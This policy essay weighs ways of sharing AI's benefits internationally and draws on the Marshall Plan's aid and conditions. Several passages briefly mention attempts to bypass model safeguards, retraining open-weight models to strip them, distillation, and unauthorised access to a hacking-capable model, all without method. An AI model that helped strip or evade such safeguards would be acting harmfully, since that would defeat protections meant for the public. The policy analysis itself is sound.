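Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 model, to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Access can also be withdrawn very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily switched both off for every customer. Companies can also cut countries off for their own reasons, such as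 the disputes over taxes and content moderation that CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* mentions.

A provider can also limit what it offers. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests sharing narrow models for uses such as health care, or general models one to three generations behind the best. The provider could also slow a model down or restrict how many copies run at once. An older model might still be very useful to a hospital or a tax office while revealing little about the frontier to a rival.

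Users usually pay for access by subscription or per unit of text. In January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model's API cost $18 a month, or about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of text were falling quickly, but an application with thousands of users processes a lot of text.

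Companies could charge less for AI in poorer countries, as Netflix does for its service, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could instead subsidise access, as donors already do for vaccines through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. The US Export-Import Bank already lends to foreign buyers of American AI, but this lending totalled only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

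API access still affects the race somewhat, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers it receives, a technique called distillation. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distilling them. A provider can watch for suspicious patterns of use, but it cannot take back answers it has already given.

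A recipient that wants more control could run the model itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies. The project could either serve users directly or transfer its model to a licensed organisation in each member country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. The local organisation could also keep the service running after a dispute with the United States, so a recipient would want this arrangement, but a cautious leading country might refuse it.

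Open-weight models share more, since anyone can download them. The developer has already paid for the training, and users pay for the computing needed to run their copies. They can adapt a model to a local language, use it without sending data abroad and keep it for as long as they like. India's national AI programme relies on such models for this reason. But a developer cannot see how people use their copies or withdraw them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. It recommends releasing models in tiers instead of treating every model as either open or closed.

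### Money

Companies could donate part of their profits, as under the Windfall Clause, or governments could tax the profits and increase foreign aid. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up global AI development funds through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, with the Global Environment Facility as a precedent. A fund could also own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would tend to rise as AI grew more valuable, which is when workers and exporters in poorer countries might most need help.

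Taxes on AI use offer another source of money. Countries with data centres can tax them, while others have to rent computing from abroad. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for usage taxes that would benefit countries with or without advanced chips.

Recipients may value money more than an AI service of equal cost, because they can spend it on anything. A country with unreliable electricity might sensibly choose power lines over chatbot subscriptions. But a rival could also spend the money on AI research, or on chips if it can get them. Even if an auditor confirms that a grant paid for a clinic, the grant may free the government to spend its own health budget on something else.

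Donors can stop future payments, but they will struggle to recover money that a recipient has spent. Shares are harder to take back if the recipient owns them outright than if a fund holds them and pays out dividends. Donors can bypass corrupt officials by sending cash directly to households, but then foreigners are deciding how to distribute a large sum in someone else's country. Even a fair distribution would give people no say in how AI develops.

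### Where benefit sharing becomes power sharing

Some transfers would strengthen the recipient so much that Justen counts them as power sharing. His examples are handing over a frontier model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) and giving another state a veto over the model's release. He admits that the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, since even an investment can become power sharing if it is lucrative and irrevocable.

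Justen sorts the benefits that the United States could offer into four groups, two of which have nothing to do with delivering technology or money for development:

- **Financial and resource benefits** include aid, energy, investment and new infrastructure.
- **Frontier AI benefits** include monitored access to advanced models and limited access to compute.
- **National security benefits** include protection in a war, help against terrorism, defensive technology and promises not to build certain offensive systems.
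- **Seats at the table** include a chance to add tests that American models must take, places for foreign scientists in safety research, and regular news of what American developers are doing.

The last two groups matter because a country may race out of fear as well as greed. South Korea, for example, might care more about American protection than about cheap access to a model. Seats at the table address a separate worry that a foreign government or company will make decisions affecting everyone. Unlike an invitation to a conference, a seat with a vote that can stop a release is a form of power sharing.

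The risk also depends on the size of the recipient. A thousand advanced chips would barely affect the balance of power between the United States and Malawi, but a few hundred thousand could shift it considerably between the United States and China. A list of safe benefits that ignores who receives them will therefore be wrong for some countries.

The controls that make an offer safe for the leader also make it less persuasive to a rival. Because of the commitment problem, China would be unlikely to stop developing extremely advanced AI in return for access that America could revoke at any moment. Justen therefore thinks an important agreement might require power sharing.

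A large data centre abroad shows how hard the line is to draw. If an American company builds and operates one in a friendly country, the host gains ordinary benefits such as jobs, tax revenue and perhaps faster service. It also gains legal authority over the chips, and in a crisis it could seize them or order the operator to serve local customers first. The US government could block new chips and spare parts, but it could not easily retrieve the chips already there.

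Whether the data centre counts as power sharing depends on its size, who controls the machines, and whether the host has the engineers to run them without American help. A small centre that runs hospital software is clearly a benefit. One large enough to train a frontier model could amount to power sharing even if the contract forbids training, because the host might break it.

Justen suggests allowing a recipient to use shared compute only for inference, which means running existing models. This restriction would help only partly, because developers use strong models to generate synthetic training data. A recipient could do the same on "inference only" chips, then use the data to train its next model elsewhere.

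Defensive cyber tools are a harder case, because a model that can find security flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so they could secure their own software. The organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements.

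The security benefit is large and crosses borders because people around the world depend on the same software. But Just Security warned that Mythos's abilities could let many more governments carry out high-end hacking. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. Careful sharing also takes time. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had been offered access but could not use the model until the EU set up suitable safeguards.

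One compromise is to share the results instead of the model. A country that receives repaired software becomes safer without gaining a hacking tool. But attackers can learn from a published fix, so the repair has to reach users quickly. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox fixes into attacks. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, and countries with few security engineers will need help with that work. Sharing results is still closer to benefit sharing than giving a foreign intelligence agency unrestricted use of Mythos would be.

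A purely defensive technology can also shift power. Justen gives the example of missile defence, which can upset deterrence by making one side less afraid of retaliation.

### Is sharing redundant, intractable or dangerous?

Companies already offer AI in most of the world, so governments may have little to add. Dennis and colleagues point to falling prices and to hundreds of millions of downloads of open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, in more than 150 countries. Most people can also benefit from a model without their country building one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that markets have spread some consumer AI widely, but they argue that many places still lack the infrastructure to benefit fully.

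About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study found that 47% of city dwellers there had access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. Investment isn't going to the countries that have least, either. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that about three-quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

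The redundancy objection is therefore a good argument against spending aid on chatbot subscriptions for people who can already afford them, but a weaker one against building networks or promising continued access. ECFR asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees of durable access to compute, data and models, which an ordinary subscription does not provide. A government deciding whether to build its own AI will care about access in ten years as well as today.

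Politics may be a bigger obstacle than redundancy. Benefit sharing asks governments and companies to give up money or advantages, and their record of doing so is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) adds that developing countries have usually failed to get a fair return for genetic resources used in medical research, despite several international agreements. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

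Sharing also faces practical obstacles. Nobody has agreed whether to divide benefits equally among states, by population or by need. Justen points out that American companies, rather than the government, may hold most of the benefits. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a company from serving foreigners, but making a company serve them for decades at a loss would be much harder.

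Dennis and colleagues reply that states can start with cheap, low-risk projects, such as internet connections and applications for farming or health care. Some of these would also win customers for the donor's companies. This is a convincing answer for development aid, but such projects are probably too small to change a rival's mind about racing. For a race, the better answer is that the leader would get the rival's restraint in return. The aid record measures generosity, whereas a leader that fears a disaster has a selfish reason to make this trade. A large bargain is therefore more plausible than the aid figures suggest, provided the rival believes the leader will keep sharing the benefits.

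Sharing could also help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run intrusive surveillance. It could add competitors at the frontier, which tends to make a race less safe. Dennis and colleagues warn that these harms could outweigh the benefits. Justen adds that a country might speed up its AI programme just to be paid more for stopping.

The usual proposal for limiting the danger is to share narrow applications or to keep general models behind a monitored API. Both measures reduce the danger but do not remove it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a broad way to bypass the safeguards of any current model, and monitoring works only while the model stays on the provider's computers.

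Withholding a model does not keep its abilities scarce for long, either. Just Security argues that restricting Mythos only delays the spread of its abilities, since other developers are likely to build something similar. The added risk of sharing therefore depends on what people can already get. Releasing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download a stronger one, but could add a great deal if the model has a new and dangerous ability.

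### How the forms compare

The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that the recipient has electricity and an internet connection. The race column describes the effect on a rival or a capable middle power, because most importing countries could not join the race whichever benefit they received.

| What the giver shares | Economic value to the recipient | Effect on ability to race | Ease of monitoring | Ease of withdrawal |
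|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped abroad | High if skilled users are available | Large | Hard without controls in the chips | Hard |
| Rented compute | High if skilled users are available | Moderate, or large if it allows major training runs | Fairly easy | Easy |
| Technical training | High over time, if graduates stay | Moderate | Hard | Impossible |
| Open data | Moderate, mainly for local uses | Small | Hard | Impossible |
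| Training methods | Low without compute and talent | Large | Hard | Impossible |
| Applications and API access | Moderate to high | Small, unless the recipient distils the model | Easy | Easy |
| Open-weight models | High if the recipient can run and adapt them | Large only if better than what it already has | Very hard | Impossible |
| Cash and grants | High and flexible | Small, unless it can buy chips or talent | Moderate for grants, hard for cash | Easy for future payments, hard for past ones |
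| Shares in AI companies | Uncertain, but rises with AI profits | Small at first | Easy for ownership, hard for spending | Hard if the recipient owns them |

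## How much of Europe's recovery did Marshall money buy?

Marshall aid probably accounted for only a small part of Western Europe's recovery. The best-known estimate is that it had raised the recipients' national income by about 2% by 1951. Some industries and regions gained much more, and the aid may also have helped governments resolve political deadlocks.

### The popular account and Milward's challenge

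Industrial production in the recipient countries rose from 87% of its pre-war level in 1947 to 135% in 1951, according to Eichengreen's *Lessons from the Marshall Plan* (2010), and decades of fast growth followed. Many people credited American aid. The Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) quotes a Dutch foreign minister of the time, who called the plan "the only way in which we could have overcome our difficulties". Popular histories describe ships bringing carbon black, an ingredient of tyres, to Birmingham so that 10,000 workers could return to Europe's largest tyre plant.

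The historian Alan Milward challenged this account in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–1951* (1984). He argued that the recovery was well under way before the aid began, that the aid was too small to explain it, and that Europe would have recovered at much the same pace without it.

The timing partly supports him. *The Marshall Plan* (Eichengreen and Uzan, 1992) reports that Europe's industrial output grew by 15% in 1947, 16% in 1948 and 14% in 1949, with no visible jump when the aid started. But this does not prove that the aid was unnecessary, because growth might have stalled without it. Outside Germany, industrial output in the third quarter of 1947 was no higher than at the end of 1946, and fuel and steel were running short.

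Comparing countries doesn't show an obvious effect either. The table combines aid figures from Crafts's *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check* (2011) with production figures from Eichengreen and Uzan.

| Country | Aid per year, % of GDP | Industrial output in 1947 (1938 = 100) | Growth in industrial output, 1947–51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1.5 | 34 | 312% |
| Austria | 5.7 | 55 | 269% |
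| Italy | 2.3 | 93 | 54% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 94 | 56% |
| France | 2.2 | 99 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 1.8 | 110 | 32% |
| Sweden | 0.4 | 142 | 21% |

Growth in these countries was much more closely related to their starting point than to the aid they received. West Germany grew fastest with a below-average share of aid, but it also had the most lost ground to recover. De Long and Eichengreen found, however, that over longer periods the link between wartime losses and later growth disappears once researchers allow for differences in trade and investment. Aid may also have helped more than this comparison suggests, because the Americans allocated it according to countries' dollar deficits, and so gave more to countries in trouble.

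### From dollars to growth

A better approach is to follow the money through the economy. The most obvious way for aid to raise output is by paying for new machines and buildings. De Long and Eichengreen put the aid at less than 3% of the recipients' combined national income, and less than a fifth of their investment. Their estimate of its effect on growth has three steps:

- Each dollar of aid raised investment by about 35 cents, so aid worth 3% of national income raised investment by about 1% of national income.
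- That extra investment raised annual growth by about half a percentage point.
- Over four years, the extra growth added about 2% to national income.

A 2% gain in national income is a small part of the recovery. In Britain, France and Germany, average income per head rose from at least a quarter below its pre-war level in 1946 to more than a tenth above it in 1951. But the gain was still a good return on the aid. Four years of aid at 3% of national income added up to 12% of one year's income, so a lasting 2% rise in income would have repaid it in six years.

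Crafts reaches a similar figure with growth accounting, which divides growth into contributions from capital, labour and productivity. Suppose that all the aid, at 2% of GDP, had gone into investment. The capital stock was worth about twice GDP, so it would have grown one percentage point faster. Economists conventionally assume that 1% more capital raises output by 0.35%, which gives:

extra growth = (2% ÷ 2) × 0.35 = 0.35 percentage points a year.

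The two results agree partly by coincidence. The growth-accounting figure is a ceiling, since it assumes that every dollar became investment and earned an ordinary return. Eichengreen and Uzan, the source of the 35-cent estimate, found that only about a third of the aid became investment, but this investment earned an exceptionally high return. At an ordinary return, that third would have added about 0.13 points a year. Half a point is therefore towards the top of the plausible range for this channel.

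None of these figures measures the value of the food itself. UN experts estimated in 1946 that about 100 million Europeans were getting fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Feeding them was worthwhile even if it added little to growth in 1951.

### Railways and coal

Europe had finished most repairs to its railways, bridges and ports before the Marshall Plan began, which limited how much aid could help recovery by funding them. In the last quarter of 1946, Western Europe's railways loaded 97% as much freight as before the war. In the British zone of Germany, trains could use only 1,000 of 13,000 kilometres of track when the war ended, but 12,000 by June 1946.

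Milward's point that recovery came before the Marshall Plan counts against the plan more than against aid in general. It does not show that Europe recovered unaided, because the United States had been sending aid since 1945. De Long and Eichengreen think this earlier help may have sped up the repairs.

Coal is a harder test because it was the most severe shortage. The United States supplied about 7% of the coal Western Europe burned during the Marshall years. If half the economy had depended on coal with no substitute, losing that 7% would have cut output in that half by 7%, and total output by about 3.5%. De Long and Eichengreen put the loss at no more than 3%.

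A coal shortage can also spread, because steelworks need coal and engineering firms need steel. To allow for this, De Long and Eichengreen used a 1950 table showing what each of 16 sectors of the Italian economy bought from the others. In their calculation, removing the American coal cut industrial production by 6.8% and transport by 7.3%. Farming and services were unaffected, so the loss across the whole economy was 3.2% of a year's output.

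Both calculations are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that no factory could switch to another fuel, and that governments would not have shifted their remaining dollars from consumer goods to coal. But they cover the years from 1948, when shortages had eased. The same coal would have been worth far more in February 1947, when British factories were closing for lack of it.

### Where a little money went a long way

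Losses can be small nationally but large in particular industries. The economic historians Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim argued in 1991 that Marshall aid was important to West Germany because it supplied the cotton industry with raw materials and because counterpart funds paid for investment in electricity. The spending figures fit their argument. Raw cotton made up 19% of West Germany's aid, compared with 11% for all recipients, and about 18% of West Germany's counterpart funds went to power.

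A cotton mill can't produce anything without cotton, so a shipment could be worth much more to the mill than its price. One bicycle manufacturer avoided closing because an emergency flight from America brought it $1,200 worth of ball bearings. The company had enough local currency, but it needed dollars. Ritschl accepts that aid may have eased bottlenecks like these, but notes that the effects were probably temporary and their size is uncertain.

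Politics may have been another bottleneck. In 1947 many farmers fed grain to their animals instead of selling it, because official prices were low and they expected inflation to erode their earnings. Getting them to sell meant freeing prices and balancing budgets, but every group wanted another to bear the cost. Aid worth 2.5% of national income would cover half the gap if the competing claims of workers, employers and taxpayers came to 105% of that income, and a third if they came to 107.5%. Eichengreen and Uzan think that aid made compromise easier, apart from any effect of the policy conditions attached to it.

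Through investment, imports and public spending alone, Marshall aid raised GDP by an estimated average of less than 0.1% in the first two years. Estimates that include other effects are roughly ten times as large or more. Austria, whose aid came to 7% of national income in 1948, gained an estimated seven percentage points of growth in one year.

That result is uncertain because the extra effect is whatever the other variables fail to explain, and Austria had so much lost output to recover that it might have grown quickly anyway. The political timing is also a problem, because Italy's prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, formed a government without the Communists shortly before Marshall's speech. The speech therefore cannot have caused the break, though it may have helped the new government survive. Crafts considers the theory plausible but hard to prove.

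### What happened in Italy's provinces

The best evidence of large local effects comes from a study of Italy, *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023). Italy had fallen behind the rest of Western Europe in repairing its transport, and American officials classed 77% of its roads and 44% of its railways as unusable. Bianchi and Giorcelli gathered records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the Marshall Plan financed in Italy, and compared how provinces with larger and smaller grants developed.

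A simple comparison could mislead, because officials might have favoured provinces with especially good or bad prospects. To avoid this problem, the study uses the Allied bombing of Italy after the armistice of September 1943. Before the armistice, the Allies mainly bombed rich and populous areas, but the later raids supported their troops against the German army and so followed the front line. Provinces hit harder by these later raids had been much like the others before the war. Of 22 economic measures, only the number of tractors differed significantly.

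The heavily bombed provinces later received larger grants because they had more to rebuild. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used only the differences in grants that the late bombing predicted, a method called instrumental variables.

The average province received $79 million in 2010 dollars. An extra $29 million, or about $3 million at the time, raised wheat and maize production by about 22% of the pre-war average. The number of tractors rose by 430%, and the number of farm workers fell by 23%. Industrial employment rose by 62% and the number of industrial firms by 29%, mostly through new firms with ten workers or fewer.

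Transport seems to explain much of this. Peach production rose by 700%, whereas production of walnuts, which keep for months, did not change significantly. Farmers with faster routes to market had more reason to grow fruit that spoils. Shorter journeys to the provincial capital account for 58% of the increase in wheat and maize, but only about 15% of the increase in grapes and wine.

The main objection is that bombing might have changed a province's economy in ways unrelated to aid. Bianchi and Giorcelli reply that such effects should have appeared soon after the raids, but farm output diverged only once the aid had arrived. This is a good answer for the immediate effects of bombing but less convincing for slow ones, such as owners gradually replacing old buildings with better ones.

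The same grants might also have achieved less where the old infrastructure was still standing. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80% of their grants on new infrastructure, such as second railway tracks and extra road lanes, while the least bombed fifth spent 98% on restoring what they had before. The estimates are imprecise too. The standard error for industrial employment implies a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 102%, though even the low end is a large gain for the money.

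### Why local effects can be larger than national ones

The Italian results do not contradict the national estimate of 2%, because Bianchi and Giorcelli compare provinces with one another. When one province gains at another's expense, the gap between them widens but the country gets no richer.

If two provinces have 100 industrial jobs each, a new railway might raise the total in one to 130, with 10 of the new jobs coming from the other, which falls to 90. The gap between them would then be 40 jobs, although the country had gained only 20. Nobody knows how much activity moved between provinces in this way in Italy. The study found no large or precisely estimated increase in population where grants were bigger, so migration was probably not the main cause, but sales and new firms can shift between provinces without many people moving.

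Some of the percentages are also large because the starting point was small. A province could grow eight times as many peaches without much effect on national income.

The two estimates also cover different periods. De Long and Eichengreen count the gains up to 1951, when industry in the provinces with larger grants had not yet pulled ahead. It had done so by 1961, and its lead peaked in 1971 and then shrank. An estimate that stops in 1951 therefore misses some of what the roads and railways achieved.

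### When could a modest transfer of AI matter?

A gift of compute or model access, like a shipment of cotton or coal, is worth most when it supplies the one thing that a recipient lacks. In the simplest case, a country needs compute, electricity and skilled people in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them sets the limit:

AI output = the smallest of (compute, electricity, skills),

where each is measured by the amount of AI work it can support. A country with 2 units of compute and 10 of everything else can double its output by doubling its compute. If it also has only 2 units of electricity, the extra chips add nothing. A Soviet sock factory had this problem in 1991. It had 50 new Italian machines costing about $15,000 each, and they often stood idle because the factory could not get needles worth a few cents.

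Real economies are more flexible, as the coal calculation shows. The value of a promised American model to a country depends on how much of the country's economy would use AI and on the next best model it could get. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a country that can run them has a good substitute for most purposes, and frontier access may add little. A country without the compute to run them has more to gain from access, if its people have the internet connections and skills to use it.

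Unlike postwar Europe, many importing countries lack several of these things at once. Crafts notes that aid has not, on average, raised growth in developing countries, and suggests that Marshall aid did better because Europe already had capable governments and long experience of markets. Even the Marshall Plan's modest gains might be hard to repeat in Malawi with AI alone, and a power line or a training programme might have to come first.

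A transfer to a rival is dangerous if it works too well. Advanced chips would relieve China's main shortage, so they are also the transfer most likely to help it race to build frontier AI. A leading country that wants to share AI's benefits without sharing power should help others overcome obstacles to using AI, such as a hospital's lack of digital records, but not obstacles to building it.

A small transfer could also settle a political argument that is already close. Ministers in a middle-power government might be split between building an expensive national model and paying to use foreign ones. A guaranteed supply of compute for the country's universities and public services could win over enough of those who want a national model. This is conjecture, and the Marshall figures suggest a limit. Aid worth 2.5% of national income can close half of a gap worth 5%, but only a twentieth of one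 worth 50%. If a government believes that its survival depends on having its own frontier AI, a modest offer will not change its mind.

The total value of an offer is therefore a poor guide to what it will achieve. The German Marshall Fund's *Why It Is So Hard to Repeat the Marshall Plan* calls it a "fundamental error" to think that vast sums of government money were the essence of the original. Relative to the size of its economy, the Netherlands received more than twice as much as West Germany and grew far more slowly. For the same reason, neither António Guterres's $3 billion target for AI in developing countries nor a promised number of chips is a good measure of success. A thousand chips at a university with trained researchers and reliable power could be more useful than ten thousand in a data centre still waiting for a grid connection.

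## What did the conditions on Marshall aid achieve, and would conditions on AI access work?

The conditions on Marshall aid mostly helped governments carry out policies that many of their own ministers already favoured, and rarely made a government do something it strongly opposed. Conditions on AI access would probably have similar limits. They could lead many countries to guard their chips or test their models, but are unlikely to make a country give up an AI programme it considers vital.

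### The agreement and the blocked account

Each recipient signed a treaty with the United States. In its treaty, the *Economic Cooperation Agreement* (1948), France promised to use its "best endeavors" to stabilise the franc, keep a valid exchange rate, balance its budget "as soon as practicable" and work with other countries to reduce trade barriers. An annex made clear that France could still run deficits for short periods.

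These promises were vague, but the rules on money were precise. Congress had provided for local-currency deposits in the *Foreign Assistance Act* (1948), and the French agreement set out how they would work for goods that France received as grants:

1. Once the ECA had paid for the goods in dollars, the American government notified France of the cost, and France deposited the same value in francs in a special account at the Bank of France.
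2. The United States could use 5% of the deposit for its own expenses in France.
3. France could spend the rest only on purposes that both governments had agreed. These could include investment, the search for raw materials that America needed, and repayment of the national debt.

The account gave France no extra goods, since the francs were its own. But as De Long and Eichengreen point out, it gave the Americans a say over two dollars' worth of resources for every dollar of aid. The francs could push up prices only if the government withdrew and spent them, and the ECA could restrain that spending by withholding its approval.

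France also had to report every quarter on how it used the aid, publish the figures at home and host a resident American mission. The Americans could therefore check whether France was keeping its promises without relying on a yearly conference.

### What the Americans did with this power

Within months, the Americans used their control of counterpart funds to put pressure on France. Vincent Auriol, the French president, recalled in his memoirs that in 1948 they refused to release the funds until a new government had committed itself to policies leading to a balanced budget. French officials were outraged, but they raised taxes. In September a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, reported in *Financial Aid to France* that Paul Hoffman had agreed to release 125 billion francs in instalments, probably starting with 30 billion.

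Paying in instalments allowed the ECA to review French policy every month, but the ECA did not always withhold money when it found fault. In August 1949 Barry Bingham (1949), the head of the ECA's mission in France, told Washington that French measures had not been adequate to contain inflation. In the same telegram he recommended releasing 27 billion francs for September. He described as courageous some sudden steps the French cabinet had taken to tighten credit and let in more consumer goods. Washington agreed to the release the same day.

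In West Germany, the Americans delayed a release of funds until the nationalised railway had cut its spending to match its revenue. This was a good condition because anyone could compare the two figures and the railway's managers could act on them. Britain lost its allocation of Marshall timber after its government began building public housing. American officials reasoned that a country able to divert money from reconstruction to social services needed less aid.

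The approved uses of counterpart funds varied greatly between countries. These shares come from figures that Crafts reports for 1948 to 1952.

| Country | Approved withdrawals | Production and transport | Financial stability, mainly debt repayment | Housing, public buildings and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $2.7 billion | 71% | 6% | 22% |
| West Germany | $1.0 billion | 75% | 0% | 25% |
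| Italy | $1.0 billion | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | $1.8 billion | Under 1% | 97% | 3% |

Britain chose to repay debt rather than build power stations, which kept money out of circulation when inflation was a worry. It also meant that the government did not have to seek American approval for each project. Britain had been careful about its independence from the start. When ministers presented Britain's agreement to Parliament in June 1948, they said that the government was the "sole judge" of how to use its best endeavours (Hansard, 1948).

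### Why the threat was often weak

The Americans could not cut off aid to a government they needed to keep in power. In France and Italy, withholding money might have strengthened the Communists, who were the main alternative to the moderate parties. Crafts concludes that the Americans therefore had to release the funds and could not use them to direct domestic policy. He draws on the historian Chiarella Esposito, who wrote about the two countries in *America's Feeble Weapon* (1994).

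The historian Charles Maier, quoted in The American Interest (2018), similarly found that American leaders "repeatedly postponed austerity requirements" when faced with tax evasion and budget deficits in France and Italy, and let Marshall funds cover the deficits.

Britain was also too important an ally to push very far. De Long and Eichengreen report that the Americans pressed the Labour government to delay and shrink its nationalisation programme. Crafts, citing Peter Burnham, says the Americans made no serious attempt to stop it. Either way, Britain nationalised on a large scale and kept its aid.

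The tax rise of 1948 shows that conditions could still change policy, but the ECA's own staff came to prefer finding allies in the French government to making threats. In 1949 Washington suggested using counterpart funds to induce France to make its farming more productive. Bingham agreed with the aim but, according to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, thought the best approach might be "finding, or creating through persuasion, influential groups in French Government" that wanted the change, and working with them.

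### How aid made compromise cheaper

De Long and Eichengreen think Marshall aid and its conditions together helped to end inflation. They start from the gap between how much rival groups claimed and how much the economy produced. The aid could cover perhaps a third to a half of that gap.

The gap mattered because governments tended to fill it with new money. A government that covers a shortfall of 8% of national income this way must create that much money every year, and prices soon rise rapidly. Every group might prefer a settlement to continued inflation, but in what economists call a war of attrition, each has a reason to wait for another to give in first.

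Suppose two groups must between them accept sacrifices worth 5% of national income to end inflation. The first to give in bears 4% and the other bears 1%, so outlasting the other side saves 3%. If a month of inflation costs each group 0.3%, holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the other side has more than a 10% chance of giving in during that month (0.3 ÷ 3).

Now suppose that aid worth 2.5% of national income will halve both sacrifices once the groups settle. Outlasting the other side then saves only 1.5%, so holding out makes sense only if the chance of doing so is above 20%. Both groups therefore have reason to give in sooner.

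This result depends on the condition. If the aid arrived whether or not the groups settled, it could also make inflation easier to live with. If it halved the monthly cost of waiting to 0.15%, the threshold would fall back to 10% and the aid would not hasten a settlement. This supports De Long and Eichengreen's advice that donors should reward actions and not just need.

The history fits the argument reasonably well. Prices took four years to stabilise after the Second World War. After the First, German hyperinflation came in the sixth year and French inflation lasted eight years. In *Halting Inflation in Italy and France After World War II*, Casella and Eichengreen (1991) conclude that inflation ended in Italy and France when the Left accepted defeat, and that Marshall aid helped by reducing what the Left lost by conceding.

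France took longer than Italy to halt inflation, although both received aid. Casella and Eichengreen attribute the delay to the French political climate and an ambitious programme of public investment. In Italy, the central bank's governor, Donato Menichella, gave much of the credit to the interim aid that came before the Marshall Plan and the prospect of more. A believable promise of aid may have helped to curb inflation before the money arrived.

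### Did the conditions change the outcome?

De Long and Eichengreen argue that the conditions achieved a lot, but concede that the plan "at most tipped the balance". Western Europe might have chosen sound money and freer markets anyway, because many people there already supported them.

De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to show what Europe may have avoided. In 1950 Argentina was about as rich as the large countries of continental Europe. Its government had held down farm prices to help urban workers, which discouraged exports. When foreign currency ran short, the government rationed imports, and factories could not get new machinery. By 1960 Argentina was poorer than Italy, and its income per person was less than two-thirds that of France or West Germany.

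The comparison shows that bad policy could do far more damage than a lack of aid, but not that Europe would have followed Argentina without American conditions. Spain, which was outside the Marshall Plan, is a useful check. Crafts notes that it opened its economy in 1959 with help from the International Monetary Fund, and that this raised annual growth in income per person by almost one percentage point until the mid-1970s. Exclusion seems to have delayed Spain's reform by about a decade but did not prevent it. Conditions that only bring a reform forward can still be valuable, because losing a percentage point of annual growth for ten years would leave a country roughly 10% poorer than it could have been.

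De Long and Eichengreen also observe that growth was fastest where the United States had the most influence. West Germany came first, France and Italy followed, and Britain came last. This is weak evidence, because it involves only four countries and because American power in Germany rested on military occupation as well as aid.

Their most ambitious claim is that Marshall aid encouraged a lasting bargain in which workers limited their wage demands and employers invested more of their profits. Crafts finds some evidence that such bargains raised growth but doubts that they depended on the plan. Sweden developed one without the plan's help, and in Italy a large supply of underemployed workers held wages down.

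### Why later conditions often did worse

From the 1980s the World Bank made structural adjustment loans, which required borrowers to reform their economic policies. Like those of the Marshall Plan, the reforms aimed for stable prices, more trade and a larger role for markets. De Long and Eichengreen called the Marshall Plan "history's most successful structural adjustment program", but many economists have been sceptical of the later loans.

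Crafts thinks the main difference lay in the recipients. Research on World Bank loans found that success depended mostly on domestic politics, and that recently elected democratic governments were the most likely to succeed. He quotes David Dollar and Jakob Svensson's advice to "find good candidates to support". He adds that the gap between the two programmes may be smaller than it looks, if the later reforms had modest benefits and admirers of the Marshall Plan have exaggerated its success.

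If a donor chooses only governments that are eager to reform, its conditions may change nothing. Suppose three governments weigh the political support they would lose by reforming against what they would gain, and judge the net loss equivalent to 0%, 2% and 6% of national income. An offer of aid worth 2.5% would change only the second government's decision. The first would reform without it, and the third would still refuse. The best candidate for conditional aid is a government that is close to agreeing but has not yet done so.

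In 1991, De Long and Eichengreen had similar doubts about applying the Marshall model to Eastern Europe. Western Europe in 1948 already had property law, bankruptcy codes, courts that enforced contracts and people who knew how to run businesses. A government without these could sign the same agreement but be unable to carry it out.

### When a country will keep its side of the deal

The Marshall Plan evidence suggests that conditions on aid work best when the recipient government is willing, has capable institutions and has no good substitute for the aid, and when the giver can see whether it complies. A simple formula shows how these four factors interact.

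Let *a* be the value of the aid to the recipient, and *b* the value of its best alternative if the aid stops. Let *c* be what the recipient loses by obeying the condition, minus any benefit it gets from the policy itself. Let *q* be the chance that the giver detects a breach and stops the aid.

A country that complies gets *a* − *c*. A country that accepts the deal and then cheats can expect (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. It will therefore comply only if:

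*c* < *q*(*a* − *b*).

Willing governments have a low *c*. Capable institutions raise *a*, because they can use the aid well, and lower *c*, because they can carry out the policy more easily. A good substitute for the aid raises *b*. Hidden cheating lowers *q*, and so does a giver that sees a breach but is afraid to act on it, as the United States often was in France.

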